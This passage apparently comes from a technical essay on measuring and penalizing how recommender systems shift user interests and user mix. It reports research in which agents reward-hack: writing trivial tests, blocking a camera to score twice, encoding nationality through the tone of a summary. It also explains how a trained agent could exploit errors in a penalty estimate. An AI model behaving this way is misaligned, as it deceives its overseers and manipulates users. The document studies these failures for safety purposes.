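after which the simulation rescales all of that user type's interests to a fixed overall length. Interest in one topic therefore grows at the expense of the others. The user base changes as well, because users who like what they see return more often.

Some drift in interests is therefore certain, and the experiment tested whether selection would increase it. Each of the 20 trials had 20 recommenders, and population-based training copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further.

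The extra drift might have been only a by-product of accuracy, since an accurate recommender keeps showing users the topics they already like. So Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same accuracy. There was less drift with selection than with ordinary training when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above. This suggests that selection did more than speed up learning, and made use of drift once the recommenders were accurate enough.

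Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift when combined with selection. All copies of the environment worked the same way in the unit tests, but in the recommender, the users in each copy gradually developed different interests, so the best recommendations in one copy could be wrong in the next. Krueger and colleagues had therefore considered the method unsuitable for this simulation, but tried it for completeness.

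Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the same simulation, over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, on the assumption that a recommender may earn loyalty by giving good service. The networks learned from clicks as before. The change was in the score that decided which recommenders to copy, which used a forecast of interests in place of the actual ones:

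| Intervention | Interests used in the score |
|---|---|
| **Fixed state** | Those at the start of the simulation |
| **Policy baseline** | Those that would have developed with random recommendations |
| **State baseline** | Those that result if each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular with them at every step |

All three slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift increased.

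Users' interests kept drifting under all three interventions. They drifted even with random recommendations, because users always become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender increases the drift by repeatedly showing the same topics, whether or not it is rewarded for causing drift.

In this simulation, every change in interests comes from what the system shows. The results are good evidence that a path-specific score weakens selection for drift, but they don't measure how well the method handles exogenous change. The only test of that is the person who leaves the path, and the agent could observe that change directly.

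### A reader no experiment can produce

A path-specific objective is hard to estimate outside a simulator. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond one step, experiments alone can't identify the effects it needs.

Suppose a story leads a reader to subscribe to a political newsletter. The subscription brings clicks next month, which the objective should count. It also increases the reader's interest in politics, and the objective should exclude the clicks that result. Calculating the objective therefore requires knowing how often a reader would click if they had the subscription but their interests had developed as if they didn't. An operator can show the story to some readers and not to others, but no reader in either group will meet both conditions.

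A simulator can compute the mixed condition, and in some real cases extra assumptions make an estimate possible. A poor forecast of interests does limited damage as long as it doesn't depend on what the feed does. The feed will choose less suitable stories, because it is choosing them for the forecast interests rather than readers' actual ones, but it still gains nothing by changing those interests. An error in a penalty's baseline can be worse, since it can give the feed an incentive to steer readers.

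The designer must also decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. The feed can still use anything not marked delicate to get more clicks. If readers' interests are delicate but the list of commentators they follow is not, the feed still has an incentive to get them to follow people who will produce clicks later. If the designer marks loyalty as delicate too, the feed loses the incentive to keep readers by serving them well. The forecast also has to start from readers' present beliefs and interests, which are difficult to observe.

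### When accidents are harmless

Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the changes it causes without an incentive are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues call such a state stable and compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but not when someone handles it at random or even uses it as a mallet.

They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. The program that computes a reward may also be stable, because an agent is unlikely to rewrite it by accident. But stability is hard to prove, while one example is enough to show that a state is unstable. The interests in the recommender simulation were clearly unstable.

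Farquhar and colleagues also describe a more troubling case, in which the content that most interests a user now would also radicalize them. A path-specific recommender shows it because the user as they are today would click on it. The recommender gains nothing from the radicalization, but the user is still radicalized. This change is agent-caused under the same-date comparison with a different feed, so a penalty would count it.

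### Approval in place of long-term rewards

More recent work removes the incentive to influence all later states, so that nobody has to list the delicate ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximize only the immediate reward $r^I$ of each action plus an approval score $r^A$:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\;\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big].$$

The approval score is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn to take useful first steps, but only those whose value the overseer can see. The same kind of diagram analysis shows that the agent has no control incentive on any later state or reward.

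In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass. The MONA model scored lower on the training reward but better on unseen, high-quality tests. In a gridworld, an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box to score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

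The protection fails if approval depends on what actually happens later. In another task, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary alone. The data were built so that nationality would improve the decisions. The MONA model made no use of nationality when a language model judged the summaries. But when approval came from letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision, the MONA model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary.

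In the news app, an editor could rate each page by how much it is likely to benefit readers in the long run. If the operator adjusted those ratings to match next month's subscriptions, the incentive to steer readers would return. It could also return if the operator chose among several trained feeds by their long-term clicks, as population-based training did in the unit tests.

Under this approach, the agent can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer fails to foresee, and it still has an incentive to make the overseer approve of its present action. It can also exploit a flawed reward within a single step, for example by flattering a user. Farquhar and colleagues advised combining the approach with better oversight of individual steps, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. Carroll and colleagues describe the choice of planning horizon as only a partial remedy for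 unwanted influence. They compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and found that each either tended to cause such influence or was too cautious.

### Adding a penalty for side effects

If accidental influence is likely to be harmful, a designer can remove the incentive and penalize the shift as well. Suppose the news app can choose among three kinds of feed, and the mixed feed is the default:

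| Feed | Clicks from readers with default interests | Clicks after interests have responded | Agent-caused shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixed news** | 5 | 5 | 0 points |
| **Political opinion** | 3 | 8 | 4 points |
| **Election gossip** | 6 | 6 | 4 points |

A feed that maximizes actual clicks chooses political opinion. A feed with the path-specific objective uses the first column of clicks, so it instead chooses gossip, which readers already like. The four-point shift is then a side effect.

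A penalty of 0.5 clicks per point isn't enough by itself, because political opinion still scores $8-2=6$ and beats the mixed feed. The penalty has to be above 0.75 per point for the mixed feed to win. With the path-specific objective, anything above 0.25 is enough, because the penalty only has to outweigh gossip's one-click advantage, not the three extra clicks that political opinion gains by changing readers.

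The lower weight helps because the penalty brings back a control incentive. The penalty depends on readers' interests, so the diagram again has a path from stories through interests to the reward. With last year's readers as the baseline, hiding election news would again increase the feed's reward, but at a third of the weight the increase would be only a third as large.

Whether to add the penalty depends on how stable the delicate state is and how well the designer can measure the agent's share of a shift. If the delicate state is a reward program that no agent is likely to alter by accident, removing the incentive may be enough, and a penalty would only create a new reason to interfere. If it is readers' interests, which a feed can change by showing people what they like, a small penalty is worth adding when the operator can estimate what the same readers' interests would have been this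 year under the default feed. If that estimate is poor, it is safer to keep the estimate out of the reward and have people review the feed when readers' interests appear to be drifting.

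## Estimating the agent's share from data

If one feed reaches every reader at the same time, no amount of data on those readers can separate its effects from those of an election in the same year. Write $b_t$ for the share of politics that readers would have reached by date $t$ without promotion, and $c_t$ for what promotion added. The logs contain only the sum,

$$y_t=b_t+c_t.$$

At the end of the news app's year, $y_t$ is 35%. A baseline of 24% and an effect of 11 points fit this, but so do a baseline of 20% and an effect of 15 points, or a baseline of 35% and no effect. Data from more readers would only make the estimate of the sum more precise, and each further date adds one equation and two unknowns. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because even unlimited data of the same kind could not separate the baseline from the effect.

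To learn more, the operator needs data from readers who had a different feed on the same date, or an assumption that can substitute for that data.

### Hold-outs and staggered launches

The most direct design is a randomized hold-out group. The operator picks some readers by lottery, gives them a feed without promotion for the year, and subtracts their average share of politics from everyone else's. The election affects both groups, so it drops out of the difference. Chance differences between the groups remain, but they shrink as the groups grow. If individual readers' shares have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 10,000 readers, the standard error of the difference is

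$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{10{,}000}+\frac{20^2}{10{,}000}}\approx0.28\text{ points},$$

which is precise enough to tell an effect of 11 points from one of 9.

The test for exogenous features randomizes days. Randomizing readers is far more informative, because big news stories reach both groups and so cancel out, and the agent's effect has a year to build up.

The operator has to choose a feed for the hold-out readers, and that choice determines the alternative policy. The result also applies only to the year of the experiment, since promotion may be more powerful during a campaign. If the hold-out begins in July, both groups have already had six months of promotion, so any lasting effect of those months on readers' tastes is in both averages and cancels out.

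Operators who won't withhold a feature from randomly chosen readers can sometimes launch it in one region before another. Say promotion starts in the north in January and in the south in July. By the end of June, the share of politics has risen from 20% to 29% in the north and from 20% to 22% in the south. The usual estimate subtracts one rise from the other:

$$(29-20)-(22-20)=7\text{ points}.$$

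This estimate is correct if the north would also have risen by two points without promotion. If a scandal in northern politics would have added another three points even without promotion, the estimate wrongly includes them. Similar trends in the two regions before January make the assumption more believable, but they can't prove that the trends would have stayed similar afterwards without promotion.

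The comparison gets worse once both regions have the feature. An analyst might judge the launch in the south against the north, where nothing new happened in July. If promotion is still raising interest in the north, the method counts that growth as outside change and subtracts it from the south's. For example, if the launch adds seven points in the south by December while promotion adds another four in the north, the method will estimate the launch's effect at three points.

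### What existing logs can support

Without an experiment, the simplest method is to credit the system with everything people do through it. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) reports that analysts who count clicks this way attribute roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue to recommendations. It argues that the true effect is probably smaller, possibly by a lot. In its example, someone visits Amazon to buy winter gloves and clicks on a recommended winter hat. That person might have searched for a hat anyway, but counting the click as an effect of the recommender assumes that they would not have visited the hat's page without it.

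The same count would attribute every political story a reader opened in a news feed to the feed, including stories the reader would have looked for on the front page. It would also miss effects that don't involve clicks on the feed, such as a reader searching for a politician's name after promotion gave them a taste for politics.

A better observational method is to compare near-ties. Hardt and colleagues describe a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, in which a score determined which advertisements got the first and second slots. An advertisement that barely wins should be much like one that barely loses, so a jump in clicks at the threshold is probably due to the slot. The first slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per display than the second, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of about 0.023.

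The estimate assumes that nothing else jumps at the threshold, and it applies only to close calls. A news app whose feed chooses stories by score could use the method to learn what happens when a political story narrowly beats a sports story for the top of the page. It would learn little about a year in which political stories won by a wide margin every day.

Hardt and colleagues use such results to put a lower limit on a firm's performative power, which is the largest average change that any action available to the firm could cause. The measured effect of one action can't exceed that maximum, but it may be far below it, since the firm may have more powerful actions that nobody has tested. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the concept can apply to what a platform could do or, in retrospect, to what it did. The gap matters less for a penalty, which needs the retrospective figure for one feed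 compared with one alternative, because an experiment on that pair estimates this figure directly.

They also prove an upper limit on what a firm gains by steering people instead of merely learning from existing data, and this limit falls as the firm's performative power falls. A feed with little power over readers can therefore gain little predictive accuracy by changing them. But this conclusion requires the power itself to be small, and a small lower limit on the power doesn't show that it is.

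### An experiment on search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the power of a search engine without access to its algorithm. They wrote a browser extension, Powermeter, that rearranged the results on a page before the user saw them. They were motivated by the European Commission's case against Google for demoting rival shopping services and featuring its own.

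For each new search, the extension randomly showed either the original page or one of several altered versions. Some versions swapped two of the first three ordinary results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. Repeating a search gave the same version, so that users would not see the page change. The setup took around 40 milliseconds. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited 85 people and ignored each person's first four days in case awareness of the study affected their behaviour. They collected 56,971 clicks over five months, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Almost 99% of them were on Google.

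Moving Google's first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a relative fall of 44%. Moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points, more than half. On pages with a shopping box, the lower position, the box and the advertisements together reduced clicks by 66%, but these pages made up only 3.2% of the data.

The top result got the most clicks in every arrangement. An operator who saw only one version of the page would therefore find its ranking confirmed in the logs, whichever version it had chosen. The original order had some real advantage, because Google's first choice got more clicks in the top position than the other results did when the extension put them there.

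This is strong evidence that arrangement affects immediate choices. Random assignment rules out the explanation that the top result was more relevant, and the Commission's case file reports an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom for a move of two places. However, the participants were personal contacts of the researchers, and the experiment did not test whether a month of altered pages changes what people want to find. In the news app, the equivalent effect would be more clicks on whichever story is at the top today, not a lasting interest in politics.

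The design also relies on the assumption that altering one search doesn't affect what the user does in the next. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept the changes small partly for this reason. A Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation had ended after one week because the rearranged results were noticeably worse for users. The assumption fails when the aim is to measure a taste that develops over months, because the effect being measured is the influence of earlier pages on later choices. In that case, the operator has to randomize by user instead of by page.

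### Bots that share a viewing history

Video recommendations pose a further difficulty, because what people watch depends on both their tastes and the videos on offer. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated these two influences with automated accounts. They drew real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 people in the United States and selected 125 users, mostly heavy viewers of far-right content, who are otherwise too rare to study.

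For each user, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real user had watched. Of the other three, one always chose the first video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. With repeated runs, this produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

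The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the user. In a regression that controlled for earlier viewing, the baseline gap on a partisanship score was 0.029 for the first sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage. The gap was small for centrist users and grew with the amount of far-right content a user had watched. The regressions explained only 3–7% of the variation, so individual viewing sequences varied widely around these averages.

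In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos, whether the history was 30 or 120 videos long. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long history.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mainly determine what they watch, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The design strongly supports a narrower claim, that someone with a given history would not have seen more partisan videos by clicking on whatever YouTube offered. It can't show where the preferences came from, because a bot has no tastes to change, and any taste that YouTube had already given the real users would count as their own.

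### The CheckerBoard detector

Gower-Winter and colleagues start from an earlier question, whether a model affects its data at all. Their method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, replaces the model's predictions with an artificial pattern and checks whether the data follow it. Take a lender whose approvals encourage similar people to apply. The method has three stages:

1. It splits one feature, such as income, into intervals and assigns the two possible predictions to them alternately, regardless of what the model would have predicted. After a fixed number of cases, called a trial, it swaps the predictions. Applicants in an interval that led to approval now face rejection, and the reverse.
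2. For each trial, it compares the first cases with the last ones and records how the relative frequency of each class has changed. It keeps separate records for cases that the pattern classified correctly and cases that it classified incorrectly.
3. At the end, it uses a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another, to compare the two records. If the difference is too large to be a likely result of chance, the method reports performative drift.

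The swaps let the method filter out most outside change. A recession may bring in more low-income applicants, but its effect is unlikely to reverse every time the pattern does.

Nobody had a real dataset in which the amount of performative drift was known, so Gower-Winter and colleagues built a generator. It draws cases from many clusters, and whenever a prediction matches a preset target for a case, that case's cluster becomes more likely by an amount $\sigma$. Each run had 100,000 cases, usually split into trials of 1,000, and they repeated each setting 50 times.

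Detection improved with stronger drift and longer trials, which give a feedback loop more time to develop. With no performative drift, the method still reported some in 0–20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues regard this as a low rate, but the upper end is well above what would be expected at the 1% significance level they had set. Weak drift can also be indistinguishable from none. In a version where matching predictions made similar cases rarer, the method detected drift in every run at $\sigma=0.01$ and in half the runs at $\sigma=0.001$. At $\sigma=0.0001$ it detected drift in 4% of runs, compared with 10% when $\sigma$ was zero.

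An operator would rarely let an artificial pattern make every decision, so the researchers gave a random part of the cases to an ordinary model. If that model guessed at random, it could handle up to 75% of the cases before detection fell significantly. If it applied a fixed threshold, detection already dropped at 25%. The threshold model itself soon pushed the data into a stable state with little further change. The method detects changes, so it works best while the model is still causing them. A news feed that has already raised interest in politics to a steady 35% could therefore look harmless.

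The method worked well under outside drift in most tests. When all clusters suddenly jumped to new positions, false detections stayed low, and performative drift remained detectable unless the jumps came more often than the trials. Slow movement of the clusters also did little harm. But Gower-Winter and colleagues explain that if a group of cases drifts from one interval into the next before a trial ends, the method may detect an influence that doesn't exist or miss one that does. In the news app, a campaign that builds up over the same weeks as a trial could have this effect.

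Artificial feedback was also added to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect for water quality and loan applications except at the weakest setting. It failed for credit-card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent.

Detecting drift isn't enough to set a penalty, because it doesn't determine how many of the 15 points to count, and a false positive would penalize a feed for nothing. The method also requires deliberate errors. Showing some readers more sport than they would like for a week is tolerable, but rejecting good loan applicants to see who applies next is much harder to justify. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that some settings would need another method.

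### What the pattern of a shift reveals

It would be easier if we could identify the kind of cause from the data alone. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) classify drift by the part of a causal model that changes. Each variable in such a model depends on its direct causes and some random noise. They simulated five kinds of change in three small models and measured how far the inputs had moved, how far a fitted relation between inputs and outcome had moved, and how much accuracy a classifier lost.

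| Kind of drift | What changes | Inputs | Fitted relation | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exogenous** | The distribution of a variable that has no causes in the model | Move | Moves | Low to moderate |
| **Endogenous** | How an inner variable depends on its causes | Move | Moves | Moderate to high |
| **Confounder** | A variable that influences both an input and the outcome | Move | Moves | Moderate |
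| **Target** | How the outcome depends on its causes | Stay | Moves | Moderate to high |
| **Structural** | Which variables influence which | Varies | Varies | Varies |

Target drift is the easiest to recognize, because the inputs stay the same while their relation to the outcome changes. This sign disappears if the outcome influences some of the inputs, since those inputs then change too. The first three kinds differ mainly in degree. When target drift occurred together with another kind, the inputs changed as they would have under the other kind alone, but accuracy usually fell further. Barboza and colleagues caution that such signatures don't necessarily identify the mechanism that changed, and suggest experimental data as one way to find out.

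"Exogenous" here describes a variable's position in the causal model, not who changed it. If readers' age has no causes in the model and the feed drives young readers away, the drift counts as exogenous even though the agent caused it. An election that makes readers with the same interests click more often on politics produces target drift that no agent caused. The signature can therefore help an operator decide which part of a model to retrain. To decide what to penalize, the operator would have to add the feed to the causal model as a variable and then vary it, which again requires a hold-out.

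### When the hold-out group changes too

A hold-out gives an accurate estimate of the feed's effect only if the feed doesn't influence the hold-out readers. Suppose that at the end of the year, readers with the promoting feed spend 35% of their time on politics and hold-out readers spend 30%. If nobody had received that feed, the share would have been 24%. The experiment gives an effect of 5 points, but the true effect is 11.

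The missing 6 points are spillover. Readers with the feed send political stories to friends in the hold-out group and bring up politics at dinner. Publishers notice which stories do well and write more of them, for everyone. Let $y(z,p)$ be the average share among readers who have the feed ($z=1$) or don't ($z=0$) when a fraction $p$ of all readers have it. With a very small hold-out group, the experiment measures

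$$y(1,1)-y(0,1)=35-30=5,$$

whereas the effect of the feed as a whole is

$$y(1,1)-y(0,0)=35-24=11.$$

A larger sample would make the 5-point estimate more precise but no closer to 11. The estimate can also be too high. If hold-out readers got so tired of their friends' political talk that their own share fell to 22%, the estimate would be 13 points.

Researchers often exclude this possibility by assumption. In their analysis of how a platform displays content, Hardt and colleagues assume that what a viewer consumes depends only on the recommendations that viewer gets. This is reasonable when the outcome is which advertisement someone clicks in the next few seconds. It is also safe to assume that 85 people with a browser extension did not cause websites to change their content. But if Google itself demoted a group of sites for everyone, some might redesign their pages or close, and an experiment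 on a few users would miss this part of the effect.

Spillover can make a penalty too weak to change the recommender's behaviour. If the reward for promotion falls between the penalty on the estimated effect and the penalty on the true effect of eight points, the recommender keeps promoting under the estimate but would stop under the true figure. Worse, the recommender benefits from spreading its influence to the hold-out group. By favouring political stories that readers like to forward, it might raise that group's share from 30% to 33%. The estimated effect would then fall to two points, even though the recommender had influenced more people.

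Holding out whole towns instead of individuals reduces the problem, because most of a reader's friends then have the same feed. If the share in the held-out towns is 26%, the estimate rises to 9 points. The estimate is also less precise, because 20 towns with 1,000 readers each provide much less independent information than 20,000 separate readers.

An operator can also give the feed to a different fraction of readers in each town. If hold-out readers average 30% where nearly everyone else has the feed and 27% where half do, a straight line through these points gives 24% for a town without it, though the true relation may not be linear. Neither design removes spillover that reaches every town, such as a national newspaper's decision to hire more political reporters. To remove that, the operator would need to compare against another country or year, which would reintroduce the differences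 between countries and years that the hold-out was supposed to avoid.

### How an agent can exploit the estimate

An estimate that is good enough for a report may be too weak to train against. Write the estimated shift as the true shift $D(\pi)$ plus an error $e(\pi)$ that depends on the policy. The agent then maximizes

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\beta D(\pi)-\beta e(\pi).$$

The agent can raise its score by shifting readers less or by finding a policy for which the estimate's error is more negative. Training keeps whatever raised the score, so it doesn't distinguish between the two, and the second can happen without the agent knowing about the estimate or intending to mislead anyone.

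Chance alone can start the problem. If 100 versions of the feed each add 11 points, and the estimate's random error has a standard deviation of two points, the lowest of the 100 estimates will be about six points. An operator who picks that version will think it has nearly halved the shift. Measuring it again with a fresh hold-out group would reveal the mistake, because the new error is as likely to be positive as negative.

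Systematic errors are more dangerous, because they recur in every test. Spillover causes such errors, and so does delay, because the feed may have effects after the operator has taken the measurement. Fybish and Susnjak report that feedback loops may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time, even when nothing rewards the delay. Suppose the operator measures each reader's interests four weeks after a change to the feed. One version adds three points at once. Another adds ten points, but only after the four weeks, for example through commentators who rarely post before a campaign. The penalty counts three points for the first version and none for the second.

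Training favours the second version if the reward counts clicks over a whole year, because the agent then earns reward from the later interest in politics and avoids the penalty. If the reward counts only clicks within the four-week measurement window, the later interest earns the agent nothing, and any delayed effect is accidental. The measurement window should therefore be at least as long as the period over which the agent earns reward for a change. Choosing between feeds by their yearly clicks also lengthens that period.

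Long windows delay the penalty. With a year-long hold-out, the operator may have replaced the feed many times before the penalty arrives. The operator could train a model to predict the yearly effect from the first month's data, but this would be another estimate whose errors the recommender could exploit. The prediction would be least reliable for new ways of influencing readers, because the training data would not include them. The learned model of simulated users had a similar weakness, as it underestimated the shift under the recommender that steered them most.

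The CheckerBoard experiments suggest another way influence could go undetected. A model that quickly brought the data to a stable state was harder to detect than one that had no influence of its own. If the penalty used such a detector, a feed that changed readers in the first week and then kept them there could be penalized less than one that changed them slowly by the same amount.

An operator can reserve a second hold-out group for checks and never use its results in training or in choosing between feeds. If the training estimate is 5 points and the reserved group gives 9, the feed is probably exploiting an error in the training estimate. The check works only if the second measurement doesn't share the first one's errors. Another random sample from the same towns, measured after the same four weeks, would have the same spillover and miss the same delayed effects. The reserved group should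 consist of whole towns, and the operator should keep measuring it long after the reward for a given change has ended.

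## User turnover as a mixed case

User turnover changes whom a system serves, even if nobody's tastes change. Some readers leave a news app because they move abroad or finish a politics course, and others leave because the feed annoys them. A penalty that treats all turnover as exogenous misses the readers whom the feed drove away, while one that counts all turnover also penalizes the feed for departures it didn't cause.

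### Changed habits and a changed mix

Suppose the news app began its year with 10,000 light readers of politics, who spent 10% of their reading time on it, and 5,000 heavy readers, who spent 40%. A year later it has 6,000 of each, and the two groups spend 20% and 50%. The overall share has risen from 20% to 35%, as before. If $p_k$ is group $k$'s fraction of all users and $y_k$ is its share of politics, the rise splits into two sums:

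$$y^1-y^0=\sum_k p_k^0\,(y_k^1-y_k^0)+\sum_k (p_k^1-p_k^0)\,y_k^1.$$

The superscripts 0 and 1 stand for the start and end of the year. Change within groups accounts for 10 points, because the politics share rose by 10 points in each group. Change of mix accounts for the other 5, because heavy readers grew from a third to half of all users, and their politics share is 30 points higher than that of light readers.

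The operator has to group readers by their habits when they joined. Otherwise a light reader who becomes a heavy one because of promotion would count as a change of mix. The split is unambiguous only because the gap between the groups stayed at 30 points. If light readers had gone from 10% to 14% and heavy readers from 40% to 56%, the overall share would still have reached 35%, but the change of mix would account for 5 points measured with the old habits and 7 with the new ones. The extra 2 points would result from the two changes occurring together.

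Neither sum identifies a cause. Suppose that without promotion the app would have ended the year with 9,000 light readers and 6,000 heavy ones, because the election attracts people who follow politics. Heavy readers would then have reached 40% of users anyway, which accounts for 2 of the 5 points. The other 3 come from the feed's effect on who stays. If the election alone would also have raised each group's share by two points, the full split is:

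| | Would have happened anyway | Caused by the feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change within groups** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Change of mix** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | 4 | 11 | 15 |

### Groups that leave after poor service

A system can drive people away without any incentive to do so. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, consider a speech recognizer that makes more errors on minority accents. Speakers with those accents get discouraged and quit. The next version then has fewer of their recordings to learn from and makes even more errors on their speech. In the paper's model, the expected number of users in group $k$ follows

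$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(\mathcal R_k)+b_k,$$

where $\mathcal R_k$ is the group's average loss, $\nu(\mathcal R_k)$ is the fraction of its users who stay, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. Newcomers arrive at a fixed rate whatever the system does, while the fraction who stay depends on how well it serves them.

In one simulation, two groups started at the same size, each gained 1,000 newcomers per round, and users left in proportion to the classifier's error rate on their group. Although a single classifier could serve both groups well, ordinary training minimizes the average error. Once chance had made one group slightly smaller, the classifier became more accurate on the larger group and less accurate on the smaller one. After 500 rounds, hardly any data came from the smaller group. Both groups had gained newcomers at the same rate, so the mix of users changed because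 of how well the classifier served each group.

The best classifier for one group was right only half the time on the other. By the formula, a group with that error rate levels off at $1{,}000/0.5=2{,}000$ users. A group with no errors keeps all its users and would have about 500,000 after 500 rounds.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose training the model for the worst mix of users within a set chi-squared distance of the current mix. This protects small groups without requiring anyone to list them, and in the simulation it kept accuracy at about 80%. They also tested it on text completion with 1,000 crowdworkers, who copied tweets in either African-American or Standard American English and were asked whether they would continue to use the system. For African-American English, median retention rose from 0.7 to 0.85. With constant arrivals a group settles at $b/(1-\nu)$ users, so a lasting improvement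 of this size would double the group's size. But stated intentions after ten tweets are weak evidence of whether people would leave.

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined actual departures using about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform, counting users as having left after 30 days without an interaction. Close to half of the users who mainly chose niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mainly chose popular ones. Users who left also tended to click further down the list of recommendations, which suggests that the ranking suited them less well. But nobody assigned users to better or worse recommendations, so outside reasons may explain part of the gap. For example, people with niche tastes may be more likely to subscribe to several services.

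### The user base in the recommender simulation

In the simulated recommender of Krueger and colleagues, turnover depends on a loyalty score $g_x$ for each user type. When a user of type $x$ sees an article of type $\hat y$ in the top position, the score changes by

$$g_x\;\leftarrow\;g_x+0.03\,W_{x,\hat y},$$

where $W_{x,\hat y}$ is the type's interest in such articles. The probability that the next visitor is of type $x$ is proportional to $e^{g_x}$. A visit from a type that likes what it sees therefore makes another visit from that type more likely.

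The ten user types began in nearly equal proportions, but within a few hundred steps the user base had typically collapsed to a single type. Krueger and colleagues measured this shift as the KL divergence between the current and initial distributions of users. If an even mix of ten types collapses to one, this divergence is $\log 10\approx2.3$, its largest possible value.

Selecting the most accurate recommenders made the user base change faster, with the same threshold of about 60% accuracy as for interests. Results were similar for other settings as long as the initial mix was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests. Nobody in the simulation leaves for outside reasons, so the simulation shows how strongly turnover can reinforce itself but can't test a method for separating turnover by cause.

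Farquhar and colleagues left loyalty open to influence in their tests on this simulation because they thought it "fine to build loyalty by giving a good service". But the same variable also records the loyalty a recommender loses through poor service. Their method doesn't remove the reward for attracting people who are already predictable while neglecting everyone else. A designer who approves of earning loyalty may still want to penalize the loss of a whole group.

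### Three rules for a penalty

If we take the 8 points of feed-caused change within groups as given, the total depends on how the penalty treats the 5 points from the change of mix. The total is 8 points if the penalty exempts all turnover, 13 if it includes all turnover, and 11 if it includes only excess departures.

Exempting all turnover treats the user mix as a feature the agent can't affect. The feed could then drive out every remaining light reader, raising the overall share of politics from 35% to 50%, and the penalty would stay at 8 points. Krueger and colleagues note that a recommender has an incentive to drive users away whenever some types are easier to predict than others. Selection can lead even short-sighted recommenders to act on this incentive, unless it is too hard to learn which stories drive users away.

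Average accuracy can also rise just because users leave. Suppose a model predicts correctly for 90% of one group and 60% of another group of the same size, for an average of 75%. If half of the second group leaves, the average rises to 80% although the model hasn't changed. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, prove a general version of this result for groups that grow or shrink according to how accurate a fixed model is for them. Average accuracy ends at least as high as it started, and the group with the highest initial accuracy takes over. Retraining to the best possible model at every step can change which group takes over, but every stable outcome still has only one group. Imperfect training methods sometimes let groups coexist.

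Standard fairness constraints don't necessarily prevent this. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) simulated two groups under several such constraints. Requiring equal average loss preserved the mix of groups. Under other constraints, a group with higher loss could shrink to a small share of users even if it had more arrivals, because increasing the other group's share reduced the average loss.

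An operator can weaken the incentive by rewarding total clicks instead of clicks per reader. Suppose the app has 100 heavy readers who click on eight stories a day and 100 light readers who click on five. If all the light readers leave, the average rises from 6.5 to 8, but the total falls from 1,300 to 800. Some incentive remains, since a feed that no longer has to suit light readers may get more clicks from everyone else. Losing a group can also make the system worse for those who stay. In an image-recognition test, Saig and Rosenfeld treated photographs and their mirror images as two groups. Accuracy was 93.5% with an equal mix, but 92.6% when only one group remained.

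Penalizing all turnover creates the opposite problem, because the feed is also penalized for the 2 points of change in the reader mix that the election would have caused anyway. It can avoid this added penalty by holding on to light readers who want to leave, perhaps with serial stories that always stop before the ending, or by discouraging the heavy readers the election brings. A feed rewarded for clicks already has an incentive to keep people, and this penalty can strengthen that incentive when many operators would rather weaken it.

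A method that Saig and Rosenfeld use to keep groups together has a similar side effect. When a balanced mix is an unstable equilibrium, training the model as if the imbalance were reversed makes it stable. For example, if the target is 50% and a group makes up 60% of users, the model trains as though the group made up 40%. The group then gets worse predictions and shrinks back towards the target. Their analysis assumes that no outside forces change the mix. If an election had brought in the extra 10 percentage points, the method would give the whole group worse predictions until enough readers left.

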